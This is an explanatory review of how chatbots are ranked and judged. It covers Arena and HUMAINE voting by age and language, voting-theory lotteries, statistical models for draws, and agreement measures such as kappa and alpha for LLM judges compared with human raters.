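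Some of this movement must be chance, because many of the lower-ranked models were so close that small differences in the votes could reorder them. But chance would also have made the rankings differ between political groups and between ethnic groups, so it doesn't easily explain why age made about twice as much difference.

Rankings also changed with the question. Grok 3 was second on handling the task but eighth on communication, and Magistral Medium was second on smooth conversation but twelfth on trust and safety. Participants chose a draw in 65% of comparisons on trust and safety, but in only 10% when asked for an overall winner. The researchers suggest that ordinary conversations, most of which were requests for information, rarely gave people a reason to compare the models' safety. Draws on the overall question were somewhat more common among older people, at 12.5% for those aged 55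 and over compared with 9.7% for those aged 18–34.

HUMAINE is much better suited than Arena to comparing groups of people, but its participants also chose to take part. A 70-year-old who has joined an online research panel may be more comfortable with computers than most people that age. Census weighting doesn't correct for this difference because it adjusts only for the three characteristics in the formula. The study also left out education and gender, and covered only two countries.

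### Votes in different languages

Arena's public data show the language of each request but don't identify voters. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) uses the language to divide about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models into groups. Some groups' rankings differed greatly from the overall one. Grok 4 was in the top five overall but came last for requests in Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. The analysis includes groups with as few as 50 votes, so a single placing like this may be unreliable. It also doesn't necessarily reflect a difference in taste, since a chatbot may write worse Arabic than English.

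Moondra and colleagues also found that about 72% of decided votes cancel out, meaning that each is offset by another voter's opposite choice between the same two models. They take this as a sign of strong disagreement between groups, but any close contest would produce a similar result even if the groups didn't differ. If every group preferred A to B by 60 votes to 40, the 40 votes for B would cancel 40 of the votes for A, so 80% of the votes would cancel.

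Rankings fitted to one language predicted the votes in that language more confidently and accurately than the overall ranking did, while rankings fitted to one kind of task hardly improved on it. This is the researchers' better evidence, but they appear to have fitted and tested the rankings on the same votes, which makes rankings from small groups look better than they are.

One proposal is to replace the single ranking with a small set of rankings. With five rankings, at least one predicted the vote acceptably in 96% of cases, compared with 21% for the overall ranking alone. This test is easy to pass, because each vote has to fit only one of the five. Even an uninformative pair, made up of a confident ranking and its exact reverse, would fit every vote that picked a winner.

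### An average that matches nobody

When three groups rank three chatbots differently, combining their votes can produce a ranking that none of the groups holds. This can happen even if everyone votes according to their group's ranking and each pair of chatbots gets the same number of votes.

| Group | Share of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 40% | A | B | C |
| Middle-aged | 35% | B | C | A |
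| Older | 25% | C | A | B |

The young and the older voters prefer A to B, so A wins 65% of the votes in that pair. B wins 75% against C, and C wins 60% against A. Averaged over its two opponents, B wins 55% of its votes, A 52.5% and C 42.5%. If each pair gets the same number of votes, the Bradley–Terry model also ranks the chatbots B, A, C. No group ranked them that way, and B ranks above A even though 65% of voters prefer A.

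In this example, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no ranking can agree with all three results. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an older idea in voting theory, the maximal lottery, which gives each chatbot a probability instead of a rank. A chatbot drawn at random with those probabilities will win at least half the votes on average against any opponent.

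In the example, the probabilities are 50% for A, 20% for B and 30% for C. Against B, for instance, the average win rate is

0.5 × 65% + 0.2 × 50% + 0.3 × 25% = 50%

where the middle term covers the case in which the draw picks B itself. The win rate against A and against C is also 50%. If one chatbot beat every other, it would get all the probability. The method also has an advantage on a site where companies enter many versions of a model: adding an identical copy only divides that model's probability between the copies, without affecting its rivals.

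But Khalaf and colleagues show that a maximal lottery can still serve some groups badly, and that a small change in the mix of voters can alter it sharply. In the example, middle-aged voters always choose B over the others. The lottery picks B itself 20% of the time, which is a draw against B, and otherwise picks a chatbot that these voters rank below B. Since a draw counts as half a win, the lottery's win rate against B among these voters is 10%.

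The researchers propose a robust lottery, which sets the probabilities to maximize the lowest win rate across groups, measured in each group against the opponent that does best there. In the example, each chatbot gets a probability of one-third, and the lowest win rate rises from 10% to about 17%. When the researchers divided real Arena votes into four groups by language, the maximal lottery gave all the probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust lottery divided it among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.

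This seems a fairer summary of divided opinion than an average, but someone has to choose the groups, and a different choice could change the result. It also gives a small group as much protection as a large one. And a set of probabilities is of little use to a company that has to pick one chatbot for all its customers.

### Whose preferences a judge matches

An automated judge given only the request and the answers can't take account of who is asking. When groups of users disagree, its verdict can't match all of them, and its overall agreement with human votes doesn't show which groups it matches.

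In the three-group example, a judge that always chose the majority's favourite would agree with 67% of all votes, and with each group on two of the three pairs. A judge that copied the young voters' ranking would agree with only slightly fewer votes overall, 60%, but it would match every vote cast by the young and only a third of everyone else's.

In an early comparison, Chiang and colleagues took 160 Arena votes from each of two match-ups and had graduate students, serving as experts, compare the same answers, checking facts with a search engine. GPT-4, as the judge, agreed with the original voters 75.6% of the time in both match-ups and with individual students 76% to 81% of the time. It may have agreed slightly more with the students, but with 160 votes, each figure is uncertain by six or seven points either way, so the difference could be chance. The comparison also didn't cover age,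 politics or ethnicity.

Singh and colleagues report a 98.6% correlation between Arena's results and those of ArenaHard, which uses an automated judge. This is good evidence that the judge ranks chatbots much as Arena's voters do, but it doesn't show that a representative sample of the public would agree.

HUMAINE's data would allow a better test. After people had voted, Petrova and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to label the conversations by features such as topic and complexity, but they deliberately kept it out of the rankings and didn't compare its preferences with the participants'. Because the dataset is public, other researchers could have a judge model compare the same conversations and calculate its agreement with each group separately. It would make sense to start with age, because a judge that agreed mainly with younger voters would tend to overrate models like Magistral Medium for older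 ones.

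## What a draw means

People who compare two chatbots often don't pick a winner. Of the 1.8 million Arena votes examined by Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, cast between April 2023 and August 2024, more than a third were draws. A ranking can treat a draw as evidence that two chatbots are equally strong, but a voter may have other reasons for choosing one. The engineer with the two etiquette lists could have any of these:

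| Meaning | Example |
|---|---|
| Equally good | Both lists explain how to exchange business cards, which is all the engineer wanted to know. |
| Equally bad | Both lists recommend tipping the waiter, which isn't customary in Japan. |
| Different but balanced | One list covers dress, the other covers indirect conversation, and the engineer values the two equally. |
| No visible difference | One list gives the wrong seating order for a meeting, but the engineer doesn't know the right one. |
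| No wish to decide | The engineer has read enough and clicks "tie" to find out which models wrote the lists. |

In April 2023, Arena added a "both are bad" button, which separates the second meaning from the other four. A "tie" vote can still have any of those four meanings.

### "Tie" and "both are bad"

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) show in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* that the two buttons for a draw measure different things. They studied 1.26 million Arena votes on models that stayed the same throughout, such as dated versions that the developer had promised not to change. Voters called both answers bad in 17.1% of these votes, which suggests that the "both bad" button produces roughly half of all draws.

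Chen and colleagues assume that each voter has a minimum acceptable quality, *r*. If the answers seem to the voter to have qualities *q*₁ and *q*₂, the voter calls both bad when

max(*q*₁, *q*₂) < *r*

A tie depends on how the two answers compare with each other. "Both are bad" means that even the better answer falls below *r*, the threshold for a good enough answer, which can change even if the chatbots stay the same.

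Voters' use of "both are bad" probably did change. For the same pair of models, the share of these votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties stayed level. In the 14 pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it rose in every pair. During 2024, the stronger model's share of decided votes showed no trend, so voters' relative preferences stayed the same.

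The rise also appeared when the researchers tracked individual voters by internet address and when they controlled for the language and difficulty of the requests. They didn't have the text of the requests, so people may have been asking harder questions in ways the controls missed. But rising standards are the more likely explanation. By August 2024, a typical model on the site would have scored about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, yet voters called both answers bad about as often (20.6% of votes, compared with 19.4% before).

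### Answers that look alike

Draws may often mean that the voter saw no difference. Bakshi and colleagues found that two versions of the same model drew in 44% of votes and two sizes of the same model in 43%, compared with 35% for unrelated models. Pairs of models that worded their answers more similarly also drew more often.

Related models mostly drew more often than unrelated models, even when the researchers compared pairs with similar gaps in score. This comparison matters because related models tend to be about equally strong, which could produce draws by itself. The figures include "both are bad" votes, so some of these draws may have come from related models failing on the same requests.

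When voters chose a winner between related models, they picked the stronger one more often than the Bradley–Terry formula predicted. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decided votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, compared with the 60.3% implied by the two models' results against other opponents. A high draw rate therefore doesn't mean that the decided votes will be close. A voter comparing two nearly identical answers may find them equally good, or may notice the one detail that makes one of them better.

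### Three ways to count a draw

Suppose 100 people compare chatbots A and B. A wins 30 votes, B wins 20, and the other 50 are draws. Dropping the draws leaves A with 60% of the decided votes, a lead of about 70 points on the Elo scale used in chess.

The simplest way to keep the draws is to count each one as half a win for both chatbots. A then has 55 wins out of 100, and its lead falls to 35 points. This rule treats every draw as evidence that the chatbots are equal, even when the voter meant that both answers were bad. If voters' standards rise, a lead can shrink even though neither chatbot has changed. Suppose a chatbot wins 70% of its decided votes against a rival. If "both are bad" votes rise from 15.5% to 23.3% of all votes, as in the 14 pairs above, while ties stay at 18%, the chatbot's lead falls from 95 points to 83.

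Rao and Kupper proposed a different treatment in 1967, based on a perceptual threshold. They reasoned that some people's "sense of perception is not sharp enough" to detect small differences, as *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) recounts. Their model adds a threshold, *t*, to the Bradley–Terry formula. If *a* and *b* are the chatbots' strengths, then

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a + t))

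P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(a − b + t))

and the remaining probability goes to a draw. When *t* is zero, there are no draws and the formula is the ordinary Bradley–Terry one. A higher threshold makes it harder for either chatbot to win. For the 100 votes above, the model gives a *t* of about 1.1 and a lead of 47 points for A.

Davidson's model, from 1970, treats a draw as a third outcome with its own parameter, ν (the Greek letter nu). Let η (eta) be half the difference in strength, (a − b)/2. The probabilities of a win for A, a draw and a win for B are then proportional to e^η, ν and e^−η, so

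P(draw) = ν / (e^η + ν + e^−η)

When two chatbots are equally strong, η is zero and both exponentials equal 1, so the probability of a draw is ν / (2 + ν). A ν of 0.22 gives a probability of about 10%, and a ν of 3.7 gives about 65%. These are close to the draw rates Petrova and colleagues recorded for the overall winner and for trust and safety, respectively. They used Davidson's model with a separate ν for each question so that frequent draws on safety wouldn't affect the estimate for the overall winner.

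For the 100 votes, Davidson's model gives a ν of about 2 and a lead of 70 points, the same lead as dropping the draws. With only two chatbots, the draws determine ν and don't affect the lead. With many chatbots sharing one ν, the draws affect the strengths, because a pair with unusually many draws looks closely matched. If every pair has the same number of votes, the model ranks the chatbots in the same order as a points system with two points for a win and one for a draw, according to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014). The half-win rule is this points system with the points halved, so the two methods can give the same order but different gaps between the chatbots.

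Davidson's model and the threshold model also make different predictions about decided votes. In Davidson's model, ν cancels out when we divide A's chance of winning by B's, so a chatbot with a 100-point lead wins 64% of decided votes, however common draws are. This fits Luce's choice axiom, the assumption that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (Firth, Kosmidis and Turner, 2019) presents this as an advantage of Davidson's approach.

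In the threshold model, by contrast, more draws make the decided votes more one-sided. If the threshold makes equal chatbots draw 10% of the time, a chatbot with a 100-point lead wins 65% of decided votes. If it makes them draw 65% of the time, a chatbot with the same lead wins 72%. This happens because voters with a high threshold choose only when the difference looks large, and a difference that large usually favours the stronger chatbot.

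How a study handles draws can change its results. Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between versions of the same model were more one-sided than the versions' scores implied, but the size of this effect depended heavily on how they treated draws, particularly "both are bad" votes. When they dropped all draws, the gap in strength was effectively 1.37 times as large as the scores suggested. The figure fell to 1.21 with Davidson's model and 1.19 with the half-win rule. It rose to 1.43 when they used Davidson's model and kept only the plain ties.

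### Draws and easy requests

All these methods treat a draw as information about the two chatbots, but a draw may depend more on the request. If the engineer had asked for the capital of Japan, nearly every chatbot would have answered "Tokyo", so a draw would reveal little about which was stronger. Tang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) that many draws are like this.

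They start from the way chess-style rating systems learn from each result. In the Elo system, the best known, the update is

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and *K* scales each rating change. A chatbot with a 100-point lead has an expected result of 0.64. If it draws and *K* is 32, it loses about 4.5 points and its rival gains the same number, so the draw narrows the gap between them.

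Using draws to update chatbots' ratings makes sense only if a draw is evidence of equal skill. Tang and colleagues found that draws weren't concentrated between chatbots with similar ratings, where they should be most common if that were true. Leaving draws out of the updates, which should have made the ratings worse at predicting later votes, improved prediction accuracy by 1–3% on three sets of Arena-style votes with all four rating systems they tested.

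Tang and colleagues then checked whether the requests could explain the draws instead. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on requests rated very easy, and 1.35 times as likely on highly objective ones, where opinion matters little. If other requests ended in a draw 30% of the time, both of these kinds would do so about 41% of the time. The researchers conclude that a draw is better evidence that the request was easy than that the chatbots are equally strong.

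The improvement in prediction is small, because the 1–3% is relative. If a system predicted half of all results correctly, its accuracy would rise to between 50.5% and 51.5%. The improvement also does not show that draws contain no information about strength, because the Elo update gives every draw the same fixed value, and a system can do better by ignoring a signal than by giving it too much weight. A better test would compare the results with a model that estimates the value of a draw from the data, as Davidson's does.

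Draws don't cluster between similarly rated chatbots, but that is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the draw rate needn't fall much as the rating gap grows. If equally rated chatbots draw 35% of the time, Davidson's model predicts draw rates of 34% for a 100-point gap, 32% for a 200-point gap and 24% for a 400-point gap. Most of the drop comes at large gaps, and random variation could easily hide a difference of one or two percentage points at smaller ones.

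*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) found more draws between evenly matched chatbots. Across 34 pairs with at least 200 decided Arena votes each, the draw rate tended to fall as the winner's margin grew (correlation −0.575). The median draw rate was 11.4% for all pairs and 21.1% for those in which the winner took no more than 60% of decided votes, though the second figure is uncertain because only six pairs were that close. Together with the results on related models, these findings suggest that a draw depends partly on the two chatbots and partly on the request.

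The evidence on requests is also uncertain, because a language model rated their difficulty and the people who made them might have rated it differently. Easy and objective requests tend to produce similar answers, so the draws could come from the similarity rather than the ease.

How the researchers treated "both are bad" votes also matters. Two chatbots are more likely to fail together on a hard request than on an easy one, so if the researchers counted these votes as draws, the figure of 1.37 probably understates how much easy requests raise the chance of a plain tie. If they left these votes out, their explanation covers only about half of Arena's draws. The public description of their code doesn't specify which they did, so anyone who wants to stop counting draws because of this result should check the code first.

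### Judges call fewer draws

People also call draws much more often than some automated judges do. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique, 2026), one language model played a customer with a particular personality while another helped the customer book a hotel or restaurant. People recruited online then compared 175 pairs of these conversations, with two people rating each pair. They were asked which assistant the customer would find more satisfying, and could answer "About the same".

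People called a tie in 22% of their 350 ratings. Of the two automated judges, Gemma 4 called a tie in 0.6% of the pairs (about one pair) and GPT-5-mini in 7.4% (about 13 pairs). The judges' instructions allowed ties and used the same criteria as the people's.

The judges might have detected small differences that people missed, or picked a winner without much reason. The study can't fully separate these explanations, and it had no real customer whose opinion could settle the matter. But the people's ratings suggest that many pairs were hard to tell apart. When both people chose a winner, they agreed only 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

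Repeating a comparison with small changes to the prompt, and with the two conversations swapped, could show whether a judge's preference is stable. If its choice keeps changing, a draw would describe the result better than a win. A stable preference doesn't prove a real difference in quality, though, since a judge might consistently favour the longer answer.

### How the set-up changes a judge's draws

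The low draw rates in this study partly reflect its design. Each judge saw each pair in only one order, chosen at random. The usual procedure is to run both orders and record contradictory verdicts as draws, which would probably have given the same judges more draws. A judge's draw rate therefore depends on the procedure as well as the model.

The prompt most directly affects whether a judge calls a draw, because a judge that may answer only "A" or "B" can't call one. Wang and colleagues compared prompts with two, three and five possible verdicts. The three-option prompt added a tie, and the five-option prompt also added "much better" in each direction. On one benchmark, the small model Llama 3.1 8B was 74.2% accurate with two options, 73.2% with three and 70.0% with five. But every pair in that benchmark had a known winner, so a draw was never correct and earned only half a point. The result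 therefore doesn't show that two options are best for ordinary requests, where some answers are equally good.

When a judge scores answers one at a time, how often they draw depends on how many different scores the judge uses. The judge in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) used only about 20 values and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. The problem was worse when the judge had to pick the best of four answers, because at least two tied for the top score in 99% of cases.

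The researchers then had the judge compare answers directly. On a matched set of pairs, draws fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the effective rate of correct choices rose from 60.5% to 80.6%. The judge was almost perfect on a few kinds of pair, which inflated the gain, but most of the original draws clearly came from the scoring method.

A finer scale can also reduce draws, depending on how the developer turns the model's output into a score. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o score answers from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 99. When they used the model's most probable score, draws rose slightly on the finer scale, from 17% to 20%, probably because the model kept using the same few numbers. When they averaged the possible scores, weighted by probability, and rounded the result, draws fell from 16% to 3%.

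To see whether the remaining draws hid a preference, the researchers looked at the averages before rounding. On the 9-point scale, the answer with the higher average was the preferred one in 67% of the draws. On the 99-point scale, this fell to 53%, hardly better than chance. The finer scale had removed many draws caused by rounding, and most of the remaining draws were between answers the judge couldn't separate.

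When a comparison is scored as a draw because the judge chose a different winner after the answers were swapped, averaging the judge's probabilities from the two orders can still show a preference. For example, a judge might give chatbot A's answer a 90% chance of being better when it comes first and a 40% chance when it comes second. These verdicts contradict each other, but the average of 65% favours A.

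With Llama 3.1 8B and three possible verdicts, averaging before picking a winner raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% on the same benchmark. It also made the forecasts overconfident, because the researchers declared an outright winner when the judge's verdicts had conflicted. Keeping the average as a number, such as 65%, avoided much of this overconfidence and was just as accurate.

### What dropping draws removes

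The decided votes alone can't show how often the choice between two chatbots matters. If A wins 30 votes and B wins 20, A has 60% of the decided votes, whether there were also 50 draws or 950. With 50 draws, half the users preferred one of the answers, but with 950, only 5% did, and a company might reasonably choose the cheaper chatbot.

Dropping draws also discards their information about quality. Two chatbots that usually satisfy everyone and two that usually disappoint everyone can have identical votes once draws are removed. If Tang and colleagues are right that easy and objective requests produce more draws, the remaining votes overrepresent hard requests and matters of taste, so the ranking describes those better than it describes ordinary use.

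Dropping draws also makes the margin between chatbots look larger. Lee examined one of the closer contests in the Arena data, the pair a tenth of the way up from the narrowest margin. The winner had 63.3% of the votes with draws dropped and 60.5% with draws counted as half wins. The number of votes needed to detect a difference varies with the inverse square of the gap between the winner's share and 50%, and Lee calculated that counting draws as half wins would raise it from 186 to 300.

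Lee's calculation probably overstates how many extra votes are needed if draws are kept. It seems to treat a half win as varying as much as a full win or loss, but draws make the results less variable as well as closer to even. The figure of 186 votes also excludes the draws that people would cast along the way. In the example with 30 wins, 20 losses and 50 draws, a developer would need about 525 votes in total to detect A's lead with 90% reliability, whether it keeps or discards the draws.

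Leaving out draws can also make an automated judge look better than it is. In the study by Shoaeinaeini and colleagues, the judges agreed with people on 59.0% of all ratings, but on 76.3% of those where neither called a draw. The second figure is useful for checking whether a judge picks the right winner, but not whether it recognises a draw. Gemma 4 called only one draw in 175 pairs.

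## How agreement between people and automated judges is measured

Shoaeinaeini and colleagues calculated two agreement figures for the same judges, changing only which ratings they counted. Such choices can change a result more than replacing the judge would, so a published figure means little unless the reader knows how the researchers calculated it.

### One hundred pairs

Suppose people and an automated judge compare the same 100 pairs of answers, and the judge rarely calls a draw.

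| People's verdict | Judge: A | Judge: draw | Judge: B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| Draw | 12 | 1 | 12 | 25 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 28 | 35 |
| Total | 50 | 2 | 48 | 100 |

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which people and the judge give the same verdict. Here that is 32 + 1 + 28 = 61 of 100 pairs, or 61%. If the 25 pairs that people called draws are excluded, the judge matches people on 60 of 75 pairs, and agreement rises to 80%.

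Raw agreement also counts lucky matches. A judge that tossed a coin would agree with people on about half the pairs in which they chose a winner. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often people and the judge give each verdict. People chose A in 40% of pairs and the judge in 50%, so they would both choose A by chance in 0.40 × 0.50 = 20% of pairs. The same calculation gives 0.5% for draws and 16.8% for B, which brings chance agreement to 37.3%. Observed agreement is 61%, so kappa is (0.61 − 0.373) / (1 − 0.373) = 0.38, meaning that agreement is 38% of the way from chance to perfect.

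On the 74 pairs where both sides chose a winner, raw agreement is 81%, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.62. On Landis and Koch's popular 1977 scale, values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial", so the same judge's agreement with people can fall under either label depending on which pairs are counted.

Krippendorff's alpha handles more than two raters and missing ratings, and it can treat some disagreements as worse than others. It compares the disagreement in the data with the disagreement between two verdicts drawn at random from everyone's verdicts together:

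alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

For the 100 pairs, the observed disagreement is 0.39 and the disagreement expected by chance is 0.61, so alpha is 0.36. This is slightly below kappa because people and the judge call draws at such different rates. Kappa calculates chance agreement from each side's separate rates, while alpha pools them, which gives a higher figure for chance agreement.

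A researcher could also place a draw halfway between A and B and weight each disagreement by the squared distance between the two ratings. Choosing opposite winners then counts four times as much as one rater choosing a winner and the other a draw, and alpha rises to 0.53.

| Measure | Pairs counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | All 100 | 61% |
| Raw agreement | 75, without people's draws | 80% |
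| Kappa | All 100 | 0.38 |
| Kappa | 74, without anyone's draws | 0.62 |
| Alpha, all disagreements equal | All 100 | 0.36 |
| Alpha, draw halfway between A and B | All 100 | 0.53 |

Kappa can also be low for a judge that is usually right. RewardBench is a set of answer pairs with a known better answer, which the standard loading software always puts in the first position, so the human verdict is always "A". If a judge picks A in 95% of pairs, it is right 95% of the time, but chance agreement is also 95%, so kappa is zero. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) avoided this in *Reliability without Validity* by randomizing the order of the answers in each pair. Their 21 judges then had kappas from 0.62 to 0.90.

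### Correlation and harsh judges

When raters give scores, researchers often report a correlation instead. A rank correlation, such as Spearman's, compares only the order in which two raters place the answers. If a person scores four answers 5, 4, 3 and 2, and a judge scores them 4, 3, 2 and 1, the rank correlation is 1, but kappa is −0.23 because the two never give the same score.

Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves rather than their ranks, but it also ignores a constant difference between the judge's scores and people's. Whether that difference matters depends on how the scores are used. A harsh judge can still pick the best of four answers, but it will reject too many if the developer releases only answers that score at least 4.

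In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had 54 models grade 1,994 answers to questions with a known reference answer. Three experts had graded each answer as wrong, partly right or right. Thirty-six models had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the experts' average grade, but only 27 of those passed a test based on kappa. To pass, a model's average kappa with the experts had to be no more than one standard deviation below the experts' average kappa with one another. The experts' average was about 0.80.

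This second test is sensible, but its pass mark is unreliable. Three experts form only three pairs, and a standard deviation calculated from three numbers is very uncertain. Nine models failed the test, and some of them might have passed if the group of experts had been slightly different.

An automated judge can also misjudge many single answers even when its ranking of whole chatbots correlates highly with people's, as happened with Bodhwani and colleagues' customer-service agents.

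### The gap on MT-Bench

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgements from 21 models released between 2024 and March 2026. One of their three datasets, MT-Bench, had 2,391 comparisons in which experts could choose chatbot answer A, answer B or a tie. For every judge, raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points above kappa. The best judge by kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had raw agreement of 85% and a kappa of 0.51.

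The researchers attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one-third on MT-Bench. They write that raw agreement of 80–85% then corresponds to a kappa near 0.48, but for 85% the formula gives (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 would correspond to raw agreement of about 65%.

The raw agreement and kappa figures appear to cover different pairs. Norman and colleagues define raw agreement to exclude pairs that people called ties, but they apply the standard kappa formula without that restriction. Comparing 80% with 0.38 in the table above involves the same mismatch.

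Their other datasets allow a check. Rearranging the kappa formula gives

raw agreement − kappa = (1 − raw agreement) × chance / (1 − chance)

For a balanced choice between two answers, chance agreement is one-half, so the gap should equal the share of disagreements. The table applies this to the average of the 21 judges. JudgeBench is a set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct.

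| Dataset | Average raw agreement | Gap expected from chance alone | Gap reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 91% | 9 points | 10 points |
| JudgeBench | 79% | 21 points | 24 points |
| MT-Bench | 83% | 17 points | 39 points |

Chance explains nearly all the gap on RewardBench and JudgeBench, but less than half of it on MT-Bench, the only one of the three where people could call a tie. Consistent with this, alpha and kappa are identical to three decimal places for every judge on RewardBench, but on MT-Bench alpha is lower than kappa for all 21 judges, by up to 0.02, as would happen if the judges called fewer ties than people did.

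Chance inflates raw agreement, as Norman and colleagues argue, but the gap they report on MT-Bench between raw agreement and kappa also includes the judges' failure to match people's draws. The 85% measures how often a judge picks the winner when there is one, while the kappa of 0.48 measures how well it reproduces all three verdicts. With draws left out, the same judge's kappa would be about 0.70, which is a better chance-corrected figure than 0.48 for a developer who only needs winners.

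Draws may also explain some differences between judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same raw agreement (85.1% and 84.9%), but Gemini had a higher kappa (0.51 compared with 0.48), probably because it handled draws more like people did.

### Repeatable but biased judges

A judge can also be compared with itself. Norman and colleagues had each of 17 judges repeat its verdicts three to five times, with the randomness setting at zero, and calculated alpha between the repeats. Qwen 3 8B, a small open-weight model, was the most repeatable, with an alpha of 0.992. But when each pair appeared in both orders, it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an alpha of 0.988 and a milder bias, choosing one position about 62% of the time.

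The researchers call this a paradox, but a judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict every time the answers were shown in the same order. So repeating a comparison in that order can reveal randomness but not position bias.

Average position bias can also hide inconsistent verdicts. Minimax M2.7 chose the two positions almost equally often (52% and 48%), but it changed its verdict in 18% of MT-Bench pairs when the answers were swapped, nearly as often as Qwen 3 8B (19%). Its changes in each direction mostly cancelled out in the average. Some were probably random, because this judge was also one of the least repeatable. Counting changed verdicts detects both position effects and random variation. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed only about 4% of their verdicts.

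Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias. The correlation between a judge's verdict and the difference in length between the two answers was below 0.011 for all 21 models. They used a single prompt and turned off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning, so results may differ in other set-ups. A correlation near zero doesn't prove that a judge is fair, because a fair judge would somewhat favour longer answers if they tended to be better.

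The choice of dataset mattered more. The judges' kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench but from 0.27 to 0.88 on JudgeBench, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth place to twentieth. One likely reason for the narrow range on MT-Bench is that the MT-Bench experts often disagreed with one another. No judge can agree with all of them, so good and mediocre judges end up with similar scores.

### The human ceiling

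The kappa of 0.48 for the judges tested by Norman and colleagues should be compared with the agreement between people rather than with a perfect score of 1. In a sample of 120 MT-Bench comparisons that Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) used in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, three experts agreed with one another 66% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49. This small sample suggests that the judges matched the experts about as well as the experts matched each other.

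Researchers can easily set this standard, the human ceiling, too low. They usually combine several people's ratings into one label, such as the majority verdict or the median score, and measure how well the judge matches it. They then compare the result with how well two individual people agree. This comparison favors the judge, because combining ratings cancels some individual errors.

Suppose each pair has a better answer, and each person identifies it 80% of the time, with independent errors. A majority of three people identifies it 90% of the time. The expected agreement is then:

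| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One person with another person | 68% |
| A judge no better than one person, with the majority of three people | 74% |
| One person with the majority of three other people | 74% |
| A perfect judge with one person | 80% |

The ordinary judge's lead over people, 74% to 68%, disappears when the comparison is fair. A researcher makes it fair by holding one person out and measuring how well that person matches the combined verdict of the others. As the last row shows, a very good judge can agree with people more than they agree with one another, so "ceiling" is a loose term for agreement between people.

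*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to ratings of software texts rather than chatbot answers. In one dataset, six volunteers had rated 400 commit messages, the short notes in which programmers describe a change to their code. One question was how well each message explained the reason for the change. Volunteers held out in turn matched the median of the other five with an alpha of 0.78, while GPT-4 matched the median human score with an alpha of 0.75. GPT-4 seems to do better than a person if its alpha is compared instead with the volunteers' alpha with one another, which was 0.69.

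The same reversal occurred with ratings of code readability. Mistral Large scored 0.28, above the 0.23 among the nine raters but below the 0.40 for a held-out rater. With 124 pieces of code, the gap between the model and the held-out rater could be due to chance.

He and colleagues also tried three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, on the commit messages. The models scored from 0.60 to 0.64 on the same question, below GPT-4. But they used the prompt from the original study, whose researchers had chosen GPT-4 and that prompt together because the combination matched these ratings best. The lower scores therefore don't show that the newer models are worse judges in general.

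### How contested items mislead

Automated judges often appear to do best on the items that people dispute most, but this can result simply from how researchers choose the items. If researchers choose pairs on which two people picked opposite winners, those people's agreement is 0% by definition, while a coin toss would agree with each of them half the time. The coin toss shows higher agreement only because the researchers used the people's ratings, and not the coin toss results, to choose the pairs.

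He and colleagues found a real case in ratings of code summaries, which are written descriptions of what a piece of code does. When all three raters gave different scores for how fully a summary covered the code, their alpha was close to zero, while GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median score was 0.45 for Java and 0.41 for Python. GPT-4-turbo still had the lead when one person was held out.

The researchers then treated one human rater as the judge and counted a summary as contested if the other two raters disagreed. This human judge led the other raters by 0.48 on Java and 0.39 on Python. On the same summaries, GPT-4-turbo led by 0.26 and 0.30. GPT-4-turbo's apparent advantage was therefore not evidence that it judged contested summaries better than a person would.

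With six raters, it is cleaner to have three choose the contested items and use the other three's ratings for the comparison. On the contested commit messages, GPT-4's agreement with the median rating was 0.63, compared with 0.40 among the volunteers and 0.57 for a held-out volunteer. Splitting the volunteers left GPT-4 ahead by only 0.03.

He and colleagues also propose a single score that gives contested items less weight. For each item, let *H* be the average distance between two people's scores, *J* the average distance between the judge's score and theirs, and *R* the average distance for a random scorer. Each item's weight, *w*, is *R* − *H*, or zero if that is negative. The score is then

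human-ceiling agreement = sum of *w* × (*R* − *J*) / sum of *w* × (*R* − *H*)

A random scorer gets 0 and a typical person gets 1. In the researchers' example, a judge gives a 4 to each of the first two items:

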